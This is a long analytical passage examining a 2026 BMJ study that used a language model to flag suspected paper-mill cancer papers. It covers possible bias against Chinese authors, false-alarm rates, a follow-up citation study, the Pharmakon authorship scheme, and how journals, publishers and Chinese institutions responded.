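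The team's reason for avoiding random controls applies especially to China. If the model's internal test scores hold there, about 38% of Chinese cancer papers come from mills, so some 270 of 700 randomly chosen Chinese controls would be wrongly labeled as genuine. The higher the true share of mill papers, the harder it is to find the genuine controls needed to demonstrate it. Checking a few hundred papers by hand would have avoided this problem, but it would have taken a lot of work.

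### The argument from missed articles

Scancar and colleagues anticipated the objection. They write that bias is less of a worry because 90% of the 433 mill articles the model missed came from China, compared with 47% of the test papers overall. They reason that a model biased against Chinese writing would rarely miss a Chinese mill article. Their table gives a P value below 0.001 for the difference, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

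Chance is not the problem, however. As with the figures for gastric cancer, the comparison is misleading because the 47% includes the controls, and nearly all of those came from other countries. The right comparison is with the Chinese share of the mill articles. The published percentages allow an estimate:

| Group of test papers | Papers | From China | Share from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test papers | 6,745 | about 3,170 | 47% |
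| Mill articles, if no controls were Chinese | 3,370 | about 3,170 | 94% |
| Mill articles that the model missed | 433 | about 390 | 90% |

If the model had missed mill articles at random, about 94% of those it missed would have been Chinese. The actual figure was slightly lower, at 90%, so it is no evidence that the model was lenient toward Chinese articles. On these numbers, the model missed about 12% of the Chinese mill articles and 22% of the others, which would mean it was somewhat better at catching the Chinese ones.

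That last difference is uncertain because it depends on only about 200 mill articles from outside China and on rounded percentages. A few of the controls were also Chinese, which lowers the 94%. If there were about 137 Chinese controls, or one control in 25, the model would have missed 13% of the mill articles in both groups. If there were more, the figures would start to suggest slight leniency. The gap between 90% and 47% comes almost entirely from how the team built the test.

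The objection concerns honest papers, so it would remain unanswered even if the model really were lenient towards Chinese mill articles. A model can miss mill articles that use unfamiliar templates and still flag honest studies that happen to use familiar phrases.

The model does more than detect that a paper is Chinese. It missed about 390 Chinese mill articles, and in the full search it left 64% of Chinese cancer papers, nearly 320,000, unflagged. However, being Chinese could still raise a paper's score and push some honest papers over the threshold.

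### What 39 false alarms can show

Scancar and colleagues also point out that the model wrongly flagged only 39 of the 3,375 controls. They say they would worry about discrimination if any country were over-represented among these false alarms. This is the right standard, but the test was very unlikely to show that China was over-represented, even if the model was biased.

If Chinese papers were as common in the internal test as among the controls overall, about 13 of its 275 controls were Chinese. Even if the model flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate for such papers could be as high as 20%. These papers also came from *Cell* and similar journals, so they probably looked less like mill products than almost any other Chinese papers. The 3,100 external controls add little evidence because they included no ordinary Chinese papers either.

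The higher false-alarm rate in the internal test, which included the highly cited Taiwanese papers, gives some reason for concern. If the model flagged Nordic and elite-journal papers at the external rate of 0.9% in both tests, they would account for about two of the 12 internal false alarms. The other ten would have come from the roughly 88 Chinese and Taiwanese papers, a false-alarm rate of about 12%.

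This inference relies on very small numbers and assumes that the Nordic and elite-journal papers were equally easy to classify in both tests. A list of the 12 papers by country would show whether it is right. If it is, the model flagged highly cited papers by Mandarin-speaking authors more than ten times as often as it flagged the external controls, and its error rate for ordinary Chinese papers could be even higher.

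### How large the bias would have to be

Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate for ordinary Chinese papers. The share of papers flagged sets an upper limit of 36%, which is too high to be useful.

The table shows what different false-alarm rates would imply for the Chinese papers. It applies the earlier correction for test error to these papers alone and assumes that the model catches 87% of mill articles.

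| False-alarm rate for honest Chinese papers | Share of Chinese cancer papers from mills | Share of Chinese flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (external test) | 41% | 99% |
| 4.4% (internal test) | 38% | 92% |
| 12% (inferred above) | 32% | 77% |
| 20% (assumed) | 24% | 57% |
| 30% (assumed) | 10% | 25% |

A moderate bias would do a lot of harm without changing the ranking of countries. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the model would have flagged about 76,000 honest Chinese papers. But if it catches mill articles equally well in China and elsewhere, 24% of Chinese cancer papers would still come from mills, compared with less than 5% in the rest of the world.

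For bias to explain the whole difference between China and other countries, the model would have to flag about a third of honest Chinese papers, more than eight times the highest possible average rate for honest papers from elsewhere. The published tests included too few ordinary Chinese papers to rule this out, but it seems unlikely. A false-alarm rate between 5% and 20% seems more plausible, and would mean that China's problem is real but smaller than the study suggests.

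### Evidence from outside the model

China's share of retractions is also far above its share of the literature. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) counts each retracted paper once for every country among its authors' affiliations. China makes up 52.5% of these entries but only about 16.5% of the publishers' output, and it ranks first at all ten. The paper calls this roughly four times the expected share, but the two percentages give a ratio of just over three. In the BMJ study, China's share of flagged papers was about 3.6 times its share of the cancer literature.

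The two ratios are close, but this is weak support because the retractions cover all subjects and all reasons, including honest error. If editors check Chinese papers more closely, that would also have affected the retractions used to train the model.

Wrong reagents are better evidence, because whether a DNA sequence matches the stated gene does not depend on the author's English. The model flagged 72% of the cancer papers in which Byrne's group had found wrong sequences or untraceable cell lines. If all of those papers had come from China and the model had detected only their Chinese origin, it should have flagged about 36%. The actual share was twice that, so the model must be able to distinguish between different kinds of Chinese paper.

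However, the screen may have been distinguishing papers by subject. The reagent result is good evidence against a bias based purely on nationality, but much weaker evidence against a bias towards flagging gene studies, which would mostly affect Chinese authors if they write a large share of those studies.

The incentives that Oransky described to Sami could explain a high rate of mill articles in China even if Chinese scientists are as honest as others. But those incentives do not show how high the rate is, and an editor who already expects fraud from Chinese hospitals may be too quick to accept a flag as confirmation.

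Scancar and colleagues acknowledge a "residual risk" that the model associates Chinese scientific writing with paper mills, and they describe their choice of controls as "open to criticism". They also conclude that the misses do "not indicate systematic over-flagging". This is true, but misses could not show whether over-flagging occurred.

### Objections that go too far

The model's 9% error rate in the internal test is easy to misread as the share of honest papers it flags. At that rate, screening all 2.6 million papers would produce about 238,000 false alarms, so nearly all of the 261,245 flags would look like errors.

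But most of the errors were missed mill articles, and the false-alarm rate was only about half the overall error rate.

The study estimates that about 70% of its flags are correct (a positive predictive value of about 0.7). A fair complaint is that this is a world average, and a hospital in Chengdu deciding how to treat a flag on one of its papers needs the figure for papers like its own.

A separate objection is that the screen excluded clinical trials. If paper mills seldom produce trials, the 9.87% figure is higher than it would be for the full literature.

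The effect is probably small. Restricting the search to original journal articles, which also removed reviews, cut the biomedical collection by 14%. If the restriction removed the same proportion of cancer papers, and the model would have flagged none of them, including them would lower the overall flagged share to 8.5% and China's to about 31%. Cancer research may have more trials and reviews than other fields, which would lower these figures further, but not by enough to explain the difference between China and other countries.

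The exclusion is still a reason for newspapers not to write that a tenth of "cancer research" is suspect.

### The case for and against secrecy

Outsiders can't easily investigate any of this, because Scancar and colleagues withheld the model and its code to keep them from the mills. A mill with a copy of the model could score every sentence of a manuscript, rewrite the ones with the highest probabilities, and repeat until the manuscript scored below the threshold.

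Keeping the model secret gives it only limited protection, though, because the original BERT, PubMed and the Retraction Watch database are all public, and the article describes the training in some detail. A mill with a competent programmer could build an imitation and test manuscripts on it. An abstract reworded to get past the imitation would probably have a better chance of getting past the real model too.

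Without the model and its training code, honest critics lose the most direct ways to look for bias. If they had the model, they could have an editor polish the English in abstracts by Chinese authors without changing the science, then see how much the scores fell. They could also replace "microRNA" with the name of a less suspect molecule, or delete every mention of China. If small changes like these cleared many papers, the critics would have a strong case. If they also had the training code, they could retrain the model on better controls and count how many Chinese papers it still flagged.

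The corresponding author, Adrian Barnett, will supply the PubMed numbers of the flagged papers on reasonable request. Outsiders can use that list to draw their own samples and investigate the papers without seeing the model. Publishing the whole list would make this easier, but it would also publicly cast suspicion on perhaps 78,000 honest papers, going by the team's own estimate of false alarms. Releasing it only on request seems a reasonable compromise.

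Refusing all outside access to the model itself is harder to justify. Independent statisticians could examine it under a confidentiality agreement, or send the team sets of altered abstracts and get back only the scores. Neither arrangement would help a mill much. Such a check matters more because three journals were already using the model on submitted manuscripts when the article came out, so its mistakes could affect authors who had no way of discovering them.

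### A hand-checked sample of ordinary Chinese papers

The central question in the dispute is what share of genuine, ordinary Chinese cancer papers the model flags, which is unknown. Investigators could estimate this share by checking a random sample of the collection's 497,672 Chinese papers by hand. The sample would have to be random, because choosing famous authors or leading journals would repeat the weakness of the original controls.

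The checkers should not know which papers the model had flagged. They would ask the authors for raw data, confirm with the hospital that the patients and ethical approval existed, search for reused images, and look up every gene sequence and cell line. Chinese institutions would need to take part, since they hold many of the records. Checking a smaller sample of papers from other countries on the same cancers and molecules would also help separate the effect of topic from that of country.

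A sample of 400 would probably be large enough. The model would have flagged about 143 of them. If its false-alarm rate for Chinese papers is 4.4%, as in the internal test, about 11 of the 143 should turn out to be genuine, compared with about 108 if the rate is 30%.

Many authors would not reply, and silence is not proof of fraud, so the investigators would have to report unresolved papers separately. But the two predictions differ enough that the investigators could still tell which was closer with many answers missing. Even if 60 of the 143 flagged papers remained unresolved and all 60 were genuine, a false-alarm rate of 30% would still leave about 48 papers that the investigators could show to be genuine, more than four times the number expected from the team's internal test scores.

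## The 2026 study of citations to flagged papers

Critics suspected that the model's flags reflected a paper's subject, prestige or country, and testing the model on more abstracts could not show whether they were right. Citations are separate evidence, because Scancar and colleagues gave the model only titles and abstracts, with no information about who later cited a paper. If the flagged papers also have unusual citation records, one possible explanation is that paper mills sold some of the citations.

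Adrian Barnett's team compared citations to flagged and unflagged papers in *Suspected distortion of citations in high-impact cancer journals*, posted as a preprint on 26 May 2026 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October. The team ran the model on 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact journals in molecular oncology, the study of the genes and molecules involved in cancer. The model flagged 4,085 papers (12.3%), leaving 29,074 for comparison.

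The team selected the flagged papers by their wording before examining their citations. If citations had played any part in the selection, finding unusual citations among the flagged papers would mean little. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) describes the flagged papers as having "fake citation patterns", which wrongly suggests that the team selected them by their citations.

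Nineteen of the 20 journals had at least one flagged paper. The exception was *Nature Cancer*, which began publishing in 2020. At the 4.4% false-alarm rate from the model's internal test, the chance of no flags among even 100 genuine papers would be about 1%, so the false-alarm rate for this journal is probably lower. This is probably because its papers read much like those from *Cancer Cell*, which the model learned to treat as genuine. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms in the other 19 journals.

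### More citations but fewer readers

The study first compared how many citations flagged and unflagged papers had received at different times after publication. Within one to three years, flagged papers had 50% to 100% more. The gap was widest in the early years and then shrank. A summary in Nature's newsletter, *Fake cancer papers get more citations*, described this as "double the citations", which is the top of the range. It also compared papers that mills had probably produced with "genuine articles", but the study compared flagged with unflagged papers, and the flagged group must include some genuine papers and the unflagged group some from mills.

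Early citations are more useful to a mill than late ones. A journal's impact factor counts only citations to papers from the previous two years, so a citation five years after publication does not raise it. Clients may also need citations soon, for a promotion or a grant application. Barnett said that a dishonest researcher who buys a mill's product gets high citations as part of the deal. Mills can supply these citations by citing their earlier products in new manuscripts.

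The second measure was readership. Flagged papers had fewer readers than the others, and people opened them online less often. This is the study's most surprising result, because papers with more citations normally have more readers too.

### How flagged papers cite one another

The team also sorted citations by whether the model had flagged the citing and cited papers. Rediff reports that flagged papers mostly cite, and are mostly cited by, other flagged papers. If references were chosen at random from the whole set, only about 12% would be to flagged papers.

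The share of citations that came from flagged papers was highest, at 57%, in *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. BMC, the Springer Nature company that publishes both journals, is reviewing the findings. Pathmendra's group also found wrong gene sequences in *Molecular Cancer*, which is a separate reason to worry about that journal.

It is less clear what the 57% is a percentage of. To count a citation as coming from a flagged paper, the team had to run the model on the citing paper. The model was built for original cancer research, so the count may leave out citations from review articles, which have long reference lists, and from papers in other fields. If so, flagged papers supply 57% of the citations from screened papers but a smaller share of all citations to the two journals.

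To estimate the effect on journal rankings, the researchers devised a two-year citation rate modelled on the impact factor. They estimated that mill articles may have raised the rate of the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* by 10% to 21% a year, which would lift an average of 10 citations per paper to between 11 and 12.1. If 57% of all the journal's citations had come from flagged papers, the estimated inflation would have been about 130%. The 57% figure and the inflation estimate must therefore measure different things.

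An increase of 10% to 21% is plausible given the citation gap. Suppose a share f of a journal's papers are flagged and each collects r times as many citations as an unflagged paper. Compared with a journal that had only the unflagged papers, its citation rate is higher by:

inflation = f × (r − 1)

If flagged papers receive twice as many citations (r = 2), between 10% and 21% of the journal's papers would have to be flagged to reach the team's estimate. If they receive 50% more (r = 1.5), the range is 20% to 42%. This simple calculation counts all extra citations to flagged papers as inflation, although some may be legitimate, and ignores citations from flagged papers to the journal's other articles.

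### Fashionable topics as a rival explanation

Honest papers on the same subject share vocabulary and cite one another. A study of a microRNA in liver cancer, for example, should cite earlier studies of that microRNA. If the model tends to flag papers on a few popular molecules, flagged papers will cite each other because they cover the same subject.

A paper's subject and its wording are hard to separate here. González-Márquez and colleagues marked 11,756 retracted papers on their map of biomedical research, which places papers by the wording of their abstracts alone. The retracted papers were concentrated in a few areas, particularly one on cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA, where journals had retracted 4.2% of papers, and 11.8% in one small part of it. Most papers in these areas have not been retracted, and the screening model could easily flag genuine ones.

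An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers are about one fashionable molecule, and that the model flags 100 of these and 23 of the other 800, or 12.3% overall. If papers about the molecule cited only one another, half of their references would lead to flagged papers, about four times the share expected by chance, even if nobody had bought a citation.

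A fashionable topic could also explain why the lead in citations appears early and then narrows. When a subject is growing quickly, each year's many new papers cite the smaller number published just before them, so those earlier papers collect citations fast. The lead narrows once researchers move on to another molecule.

The study controls for topic only in part. All 20 journals cover molecular oncology, which removes the biggest differences, such as the one between gene studies and patient surveys. 许 describes no finer matching by molecule or cancer type. Topic could still matter a good deal within molecular oncology, since papers on a long non-coding RNA in gastric cancer and papers on the structure of a well-known tumour protein belong to separate literatures.

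Researchers who look for collusion between journals have faced the same problem. In *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021) developed an algorithm that searches for groups of journals exchanging too many citations. It compares the actual number of citations with the number a null model predicts for journals that are simply active in the same scientific community.

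A later audit, *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026), shows how much that comparison matters. It tested detection methods on journals that Clarivate, which calculates impact factors, had listed for "stacking", in which journals inflate one another's citation counts. The main test flagged 9 of the 28 listed journals (32%), compared with 2.3% of all journals. A version of one test that treated all journals as a single community flagged 3.4 times as many journals and was worse at singling out the ones on Clarivate's list. A test that makes no allowance for ordinary citation between related journals can evidently flag it as collusion.

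For the cancer papers, the most useful comparison would be between flagged and unflagged papers from the same year on the same molecule and type of cancer. In the invented example, all 200 papers about the molecule cite flagged papers equally often, whether or not they are flagged themselves. If mills are selling citations, the flagged papers should cite other flagged papers more often than the unflagged ones do.

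References might also reveal a paper mill. A mill that wants to promote its earlier papers has to cite them in the manuscripts it is currently selling, even one on an unrelated gene. Frequent citations between flagged papers with no subject in common would be hard to explain by the popularity of a research topic.

A convincing comparison would have to match papers by country as well as topic. Researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country, and the model flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers in the earlier search, so some of the clustering could simply be Chinese laboratories citing one another.

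### Whether the readership gap answers the objection

The low readership counts against the idea that flagged papers are just popular. A fashionable molecule should attract readers as well as citations, but these papers had more citations and fewer readers. Authors could cite a paper they had never opened if a mill had put together their reference list.

But a topic can produce many citations without being popular if a few research groups publish a great deal and cite each other constantly. Ten laboratories that each write ten papers a year can give one another many citations while hardly anyone else reads their work. Such a field would show the same combination of high citations and low readership even without a paper mill.

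Readership figures may also miss some readers. They often come from reference managers such as Mendeley, programs in which researchers store papers they plan to read or cite. If scientists in China use other programs, a paper with a mainly Chinese audience will appear to have fewer readers than it has. Counts of online visits were also low and are less affected by this problem, although they miss people who read a copy on another site or get the file from a colleague.

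The readership gap therefore weakens the topic explanation without ruling it out. Paper mills explain all the results more simply, since a mill that sells citations would produce the early lead, the mutual citation and the lack of readers. The topic explanation holds only if the model singled out subjects that are growing quickly, whose researchers often cite one another, and that outsiders rarely read about. Some areas of non-coding RNA research may well fit that description, but it is a lot to assume about 4,085 papers in 19 journals.

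René Aquarius of the university medical centre in Nijmegen told 许 that people who monitor research integrity had long suspected mills of inflating citations, and that it was great to see this confirmed in such a clever way. "Confirmed" is too strong without a comparison of papers on the same topic. QUT's *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026) more accurately calls the manipulation "likely". The citation results are still among the better evidence that the model detects more than a style of writing.

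### What false alarms would do to the citation gap

Adam Day doubted the results because of the model's false alarms, and Barnett replied that the sample was large enough for the overall trends to hold. False alarms can raise or lower the study's results, depending on how often other researchers cite the wrongly flagged papers.

Day's objection strengthens the team's finding if the wrongly flagged papers collect no more citations than unflagged papers, because they then make the gap between mill articles and unflagged papers look too small. The model's test scores suggest that somewhere between 250 and 1,300 of the 4,085 flagged papers are false alarms. At the upper figure, about a third of the flagged papers, the mill articles would need 75% to 150% more citations than unflagged papers to raise the average for all flagged papers by 50% to 100%.

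The false alarms could instead be honest papers on heavily cited subjects, which is what the topic explanation predicts. They would then exaggerate the gap. To produce all of it by themselves, with mill articles cited no more than unflagged papers, they would need far more citations than usual:

| Share of flagged papers that are false alarms | Needed for a 50% gap | Needed for a 100% gap |
|---|---|---|
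| 6% (external test scores) | 9 times the unflagged average | 18 times |
| One third (internal test scores) | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| One half (assumed) | 2 times | 3 times |

The first row is not credible. The second is unlikely, because it would require more than a thousand papers to average four times the usual number of citations. False alarms therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, unless the model makes many more mistakes in these journals than it did in testing. They could still explain part of it, and Barnett's point about sample size doesn't address that part.

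Rediff reports that the researchers see these citation patterns as a practical basis for screening. An editor can't know how often others will cite a new manuscript, but can check its reference list on the day it arrives. Many flagged papers in that list would be a reason to ask the authors for their data. But honest authors in a field full of mill articles would have such lists too, because they have to cite the field's literature.

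### The Pharmakon papers and clinical guidelines

Suspect papers can do more harm when documents outside the research literature cite them. An analysis from August 2026 examined such citations to a set of papers unrelated to the cancer model. These papers are connected to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, which presented itself as a group of scientists. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) explains that the network was a scheme for selling authorship and that its name began to appear on papers in 2019.

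The scheme came to light in 2022, after an academic complained on Twitter that a published paper had plagiarised their work. *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) describes how investigators noticed that the paper's supposed funder, Pharmakon, was missing from a standard register of research organisations, then searched for the name in other papers. Their final set had 120 publications with 312 authors in 40 countries. Of the 232 organisations the authors listed, 51 were not academic, and some were hotels, conferences or private addresses.

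Most of these papers appeared in journals of pharmacology, neuroscience and related fields, and many were reviews. The evidence against them also differs, because a false affiliation suggests that somebody sold places in the author list but does not show that the content is wrong. Some authors may not have known their names were on a paper.

For the August analysis, McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, followed nearly 2,000 publications into documents that might affect treatment, policy or industry:

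| Type of document | Publications cited | Share of about 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 480 | 24% |
| Policy documents | 57 | 3% |
| Clinical guidelines | 12 | 0.6% |

Retraction Watch writes that all three kinds of document cite the papers "frequently", which is fair for patents but not for guidelines. McIntosh argues that questionable research has the same chance as other work of influencing policy and clinical guidance. These counts can't establish that without the same figures for similar papers that have no link to Pharmakon.

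Retraction Watch describes the 2,000 publications as papers on which at least one author gave Pharmakon as an affiliation. But when McIntosh and colleagues searched the full text of papers for "Pharmakon Neuroscience" in January 2026, they found only 140 documents. The larger set may include other work by the same authors. If so, many of the 2,000 publications could be honest, and the 12 cited in guidelines might include few or none that carried the false affiliation.

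A citation in a guideline doesn't always influence the treatment the guideline recommends. The guideline may cite a paper for a background remark about how common a disease is, or as one of 20 studies that agree. To find out whether the 12 papers affected any patients, someone would have to read each guideline and see what would change without those papers.

The 12 papers can't be used to estimate how many flagged cancer papers have reached guidelines. Treatment guidelines rely mainly on clinical trials and reviews of them, and the cancer screen excluded both. It most often flagged laboratory studies of genes and possible treatments. A company choosing a drug target seems more likely to use those studies than a panel of doctors deciding between two established therapies is, so patents may be the more relevant comparison.

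The Pharmakon case shows how a suspect paper can stay available to guideline authors for years. The 120 publications identified in the earlier study appeared with established publishers and had collected 7,042 citations, so neither their publishers nor their citation counts would have put a reader off. By late 2025 journals had retracted only three. Guideline authors who looked up every reference in the Retraction Watch database would have found no warning about the rest.

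## What journals, publishers and integrity groups did in 2026

When the BMJ study came out in January 2026, three journals were already using its model to screen new manuscripts. Rejecting a mill manuscript is much easier than retracting a published paper, because an editor can reject it without proving fraud. A retraction usually takes an investigation and often an argument with the authors.

### The pilot in three journals

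The three journals belong to one major publisher, which Scancar and colleagues do not name. The model screens incoming cancer manuscripts in the journals' online submission systems. According to QUT, editors can then identify suspect manuscripts before sending them to reviewers.

Staff check each flagged manuscript a second time, using several detection tools and their own expertise. People make every decision, and the journals reject a manuscript only after finding a serious integrity problem. The journals do not tell authors about flags, because mills could use that information to change their templates.

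How useful the flags are depends on how many mill manuscripts a journal receives. In their 2022 report, COPE and STM estimated that 2% to 46% of submissions were suspect, with an average of 14%. The table applies the model's internal test scores to 1,000 manuscripts at each of these levels.

| Share of manuscripts from mills | Mill manuscripts flagged | Mill manuscripts missed | Genuine manuscripts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
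|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 3 | 43 | 29% |
| 14% | 121 | 19 | 38 | 76% |
| 46% | 398 | 62 | 24 | 94% |

At a journal that receives few paper-mill manuscripts, seven in ten of the model's flags would be wrong, so the second round of checks is essential. At a journal that receives many, nearly every flag would be right, but the model would miss 62 mill manuscripts.

Even these figures may overstate how well the model would do on raw manuscripts. Scancar and colleagues tested it on published papers, whose abstracts editors and reviewers had often already improved.

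The pilot doesn't show how accurate the model is on real submissions. The team collected no data during it, so there is no count of how many manuscripts the model flagged or how many of those turned out to have serious problems. That seems a wasted opportunity. The journals could measure the model's accuracy by recording the outcome of each second round and running the same checks on a random sample of unflagged manuscripts.

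If a journal doesn't tell authors why it is questioning their work, an honest author may face a delay and a request for raw data without understanding the reason. A mill that submits a hundred manuscripts can still work out much of what the journal is hiding by seeing which ones attract unusual questions. A journal could avoid both problems by asking for the original data behind every laboratory study, as the editor of *Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* did. The request would then single nobody out and reveal nothing about the model.

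### Screening tools that publishers share

A paper mill can send a manuscript rejected by one journal to another the same day, so publishers benefit from pooling their checks. The STM Integrity Hub, run by the publishers' trade association, lets them do this. One of its tools compares manuscripts across publishers to find any under review at two journals at once. No publisher could do this alone, because it can't see what its competitors have received. Other tools check for signs of paper mills, and the journal's staff decide what to do about an alert.

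One such tool is the Papermill Alarm from Clear Skies, Adam Day's company. It compares a manuscript's wording with that of known mill articles and gives a traffic-light rating. The BMJ model works in much the same way. Two programs trained on similar retractions may make the same mistakes, so a journal should not treat flags from both as independent evidence.

A match in the check for duplicate submissions is stronger evidence of misconduct, though not necessarily of a paper mill, because it does not depend on writing style. Journals forbid authors to submit a manuscript to more than one journal at a time, and those who do so have little excuse. But a mill can evade the check by submitting to one journal at a time or rewording each copy.

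To judge whether such tools work, outsiders would need to know how many alerts were confirmed by later investigation. A large number of blocked manuscripts would not be enough evidence, because false alarms also raise the total.

United2Act grew out of a 2023 meeting organised by COPE and STM. It brings publishers, universities and researchers together to work on education about paper mills, research into them, faster correction of published papers and better ways to verify authors' identities. It does not screen manuscripts, and although it can make recommendations, it cannot make a publisher retract a paper.

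Some small publishers rely more on people. In *Fake papers, flawed research and AI* (Kovac, 2026), Alice Black of CSIRO Publishing in Australia said "we can have human eyes on every paper". But small size helps only if a publisher has people check every paper, since small and medium-sized publishers had the highest shares of flagged papers. Barnett told Kovac that "a lot of journals don't ask questions".

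### The BMJ editorial

On 26 March 2026 *The BMJ* published *AI for detecting paper mill papers*, an editorial by Cristina Candal-Pedreira and Alberto Ruano-Ravina. *BMJ: AI for detecting paper mills* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) gives extracts. The editorial calls paper mills a "systemic threat to research integrity" and the study "timely and necessary", but says only that large-scale detection "might be feasible".

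Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina also want to change what journals and researchers gain from mill articles. They suggest showing each journal's number and rate of retractions next to its impact factor. They also suggest marking retracted papers and expressions of concern in researchers' online profiles, such as those on ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent ID numbers.

The first proposal would make it harder for a journal to advertise a high impact factor that came partly from mill articles. But a journal's retraction rate depends on how hard it looks for mill articles as well as how many it has published. Suppose two journals have each published 1,000 papers, including 100 from mills. One investigates and retracts 80, while the other ignores complaints and retracts two. Their retraction rates are 8% and 0.2%, so the careless journal looks 40 times better. Also showing how many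 complaints are unanswered, and how long each has waited, would reduce the incentive to ignore them.

The second proposal has a similar problem. Journals also retract papers for honest errors, sometimes at the authors' request. If every retraction leaves the same mark on a profile, researchers who discover their own mistake have an incentive not to report it. The mark would need to state the reason for the retraction, but many retraction notices are vague about it.

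### What happened to the flagged papers

The 261,245 flagged papers are still not on any public list. Barnett provides their PubMed IDs on reasonable request, so a publisher can find out which of its own papers were flagged and investigate them without a public accusation.

BMC has the most direct reason to respond, because two of its journals, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, stood out in the citation study. Selene Carey, BMC's publishing director, said in summer 2026 that the company was reviewing the findings and would act where appropriate, 许 reports. While the review was under way, Carey would not discuss whether suspect papers had inflated the journals' impact factors.

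BMC is investigating journals whose high impact factors are good for its business, so the result would be more convincing if the review included an outside member. BMC could start with the *Molecular Cancer* papers in which Pathmendra's group found wrong gene sequences, since that would not require trusting the model.

Journals retracted suspected mill articles in 2026, but there is little sign that the BMJ study prompted this. The clearest example is *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, which withdrew 119 papers in October during investigations into suspected mill activity and other concerns. According to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026), Clarivate had already put the journal on hold in 2024 and removed it from its Web of Science index in May 2025. The publisher stopped accepting new manuscripts two months later.

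The journal with the highest flagged share in the BMJ study, the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, has also retracted papers over specific faults, including a 2020 study by Chen, Yuan and colleagues of a long non-coding RNA in gastric cancer. According to the retraction note, the journal had investigated concerns about gene sequences and cell lines that nobody could verify. A flag may help an editor decide which paper to check first, but the reasons given for this retraction came from the paper's contents.

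If journals kept retracting 119 flagged papers a month, they would need more than 180 years to get through the list. Retracting only the 153,000 mill articles estimated from the internal test scores would take 107 years at that pace, or 19 years at the rate of Hindawi's mass retractions in 2023.

### A liver cancer paper with nearly 200 citations

A well-known error can stay in the literature for a long time. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times*, published on 30 November 2026, concerns a study of a common form of liver cancer. Jennifer Byrne immediately noticed the name of the study's main cell line, SMMC-7721. Researchers have used it as a model of liver cancer, but the cells are really HeLa, from cervical cancer.

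Results from such cells may be real but of little use for understanding the liver. The cell line was only one of the paper's problems, and it does not by itself suggest a paper mill. The paper had nearly 200 citations, which few papers collect quickly, so other researchers had probably been building on it for years.

A 2025 case involving the same cell line shows more clearly how a correction proceeds. The paper, in the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, was about MIR31HG, a long non-coding RNA, in liver cancer. According to the *Retraction Note*, the authors had asked the journal for a correction. Tests showed that their SMMC-7721 cells were HeLa, and the journal retracted the paper. Under the editorial's proposal, their profiles would carry a mark much like that of someone who had bought a paper, even though they had approached the journal themselves.

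Publishers could also use cell lines to flag many papers with little effort. A publisher could search the full text of all its papers for SMMC-7721, BGC-823 and other names on the public lists of misidentified lines, and attach a notice to each match explaining what the cells really are. It could do this without accusing anyone or estimating anyone's honesty. Readers would learn what they most need to know, and the publisher could decide later which papers to retract.

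### Measures in China

Because 68% of the flagged papers came from China, action by Chinese hospitals, universities and courts may matter more than any publisher's software. In early 2025 the country's Supreme People's Court called on lower courts to crack down on paper mills. Until then, most penalties had fallen on the researchers who bought papers rather than the companies that sold them.

On 12 June 2026 the National Health Commission, which oversees hospitals, published 12 cases of research misconduct. 科技日报's *编造研究过程、违规署名……12起科研失信行为被通报！* (2026) reports that the offences included trading in experimental data, having others write and submit papers, inventing research and taking authorship without a real contribution. The first two closely resemble what paper mills sell. Naming offenders publicly may well frighten other buyers, but 12 cases will do little to change a doctor's estimate of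 the risk while promotion still depends on publishing.

Universities moved faster when a case attracted public attention. In late March and early April 2026, a science blogger posted videos alleging fraud in a January 2025 *Nature* paper from Tongji University in Shanghai. The paper described how a human protein, HDAC6, regulates DNA damage. The university announced an investigation on 16 April, and *Nature* added an editorial note a week later, according to Caixin Global (2026). On 6 May, Tongji said it had found misconduct. It removed the corresponding author as dean of life sciences, barred them for two years from promotion and from applying for research funding, and ended the first author's employment.

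*Nature* retracted the paper on 30 July, about four months after the videos. The retraction notice, reproduced in Chinese in 科学网's *同济大学、南开大学2篇涉学术不端论文，被Nature及子刊撤稿* (2026), gives an idea of how much work a fair procedure takes. The editors examined the authors' explanations and the university's report, and tried to contact all 25 authors. Three agreed with the retraction, five objected, 16 did not reply, and the editors could not reach one.

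On the same day, *Nature Cancer* retracted a 2024 colorectal cancer paper from Nankai University in Tianjin. The university had removed a dean and dismissed the first author. The authors admitted that someone had altered the numerical data and used "templated" datasets. The citation study had found no flagged papers in *Nature Cancer*, but it stopped at 2023 and so did not include this one. Even if it had, a program that reads only titles and abstracts could not have detected repeated decimals in a spreadsheet.

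Neither retraction notice attributes the paper to a mill. The two cases suggest that Chinese universities can investigate quickly and punish senior people, at least when a famous journal and a large online audience are involved, which is not the case for an ordinary gastric cancer paper from a provincial hospital.

### Acting on flags at scale

The argument for acting on the whole list without delay is that researchers plan experiments around false results, as Frank Cackowski did in Detroit, and companies may cite them in patents. Checking papers only when a volunteer complains has worked badly, even for errors that are easy to confirm. For example, journals have corrected few of the papers on Park's list of wrong sequences.

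However, a public label on every flagged paper would also harm the researchers who wrote the genuine ones, which the BMJ team estimates at about 78,000 papers. These researchers had only written conventional abstracts, and they could not defend themselves against a flag that nobody can explain.

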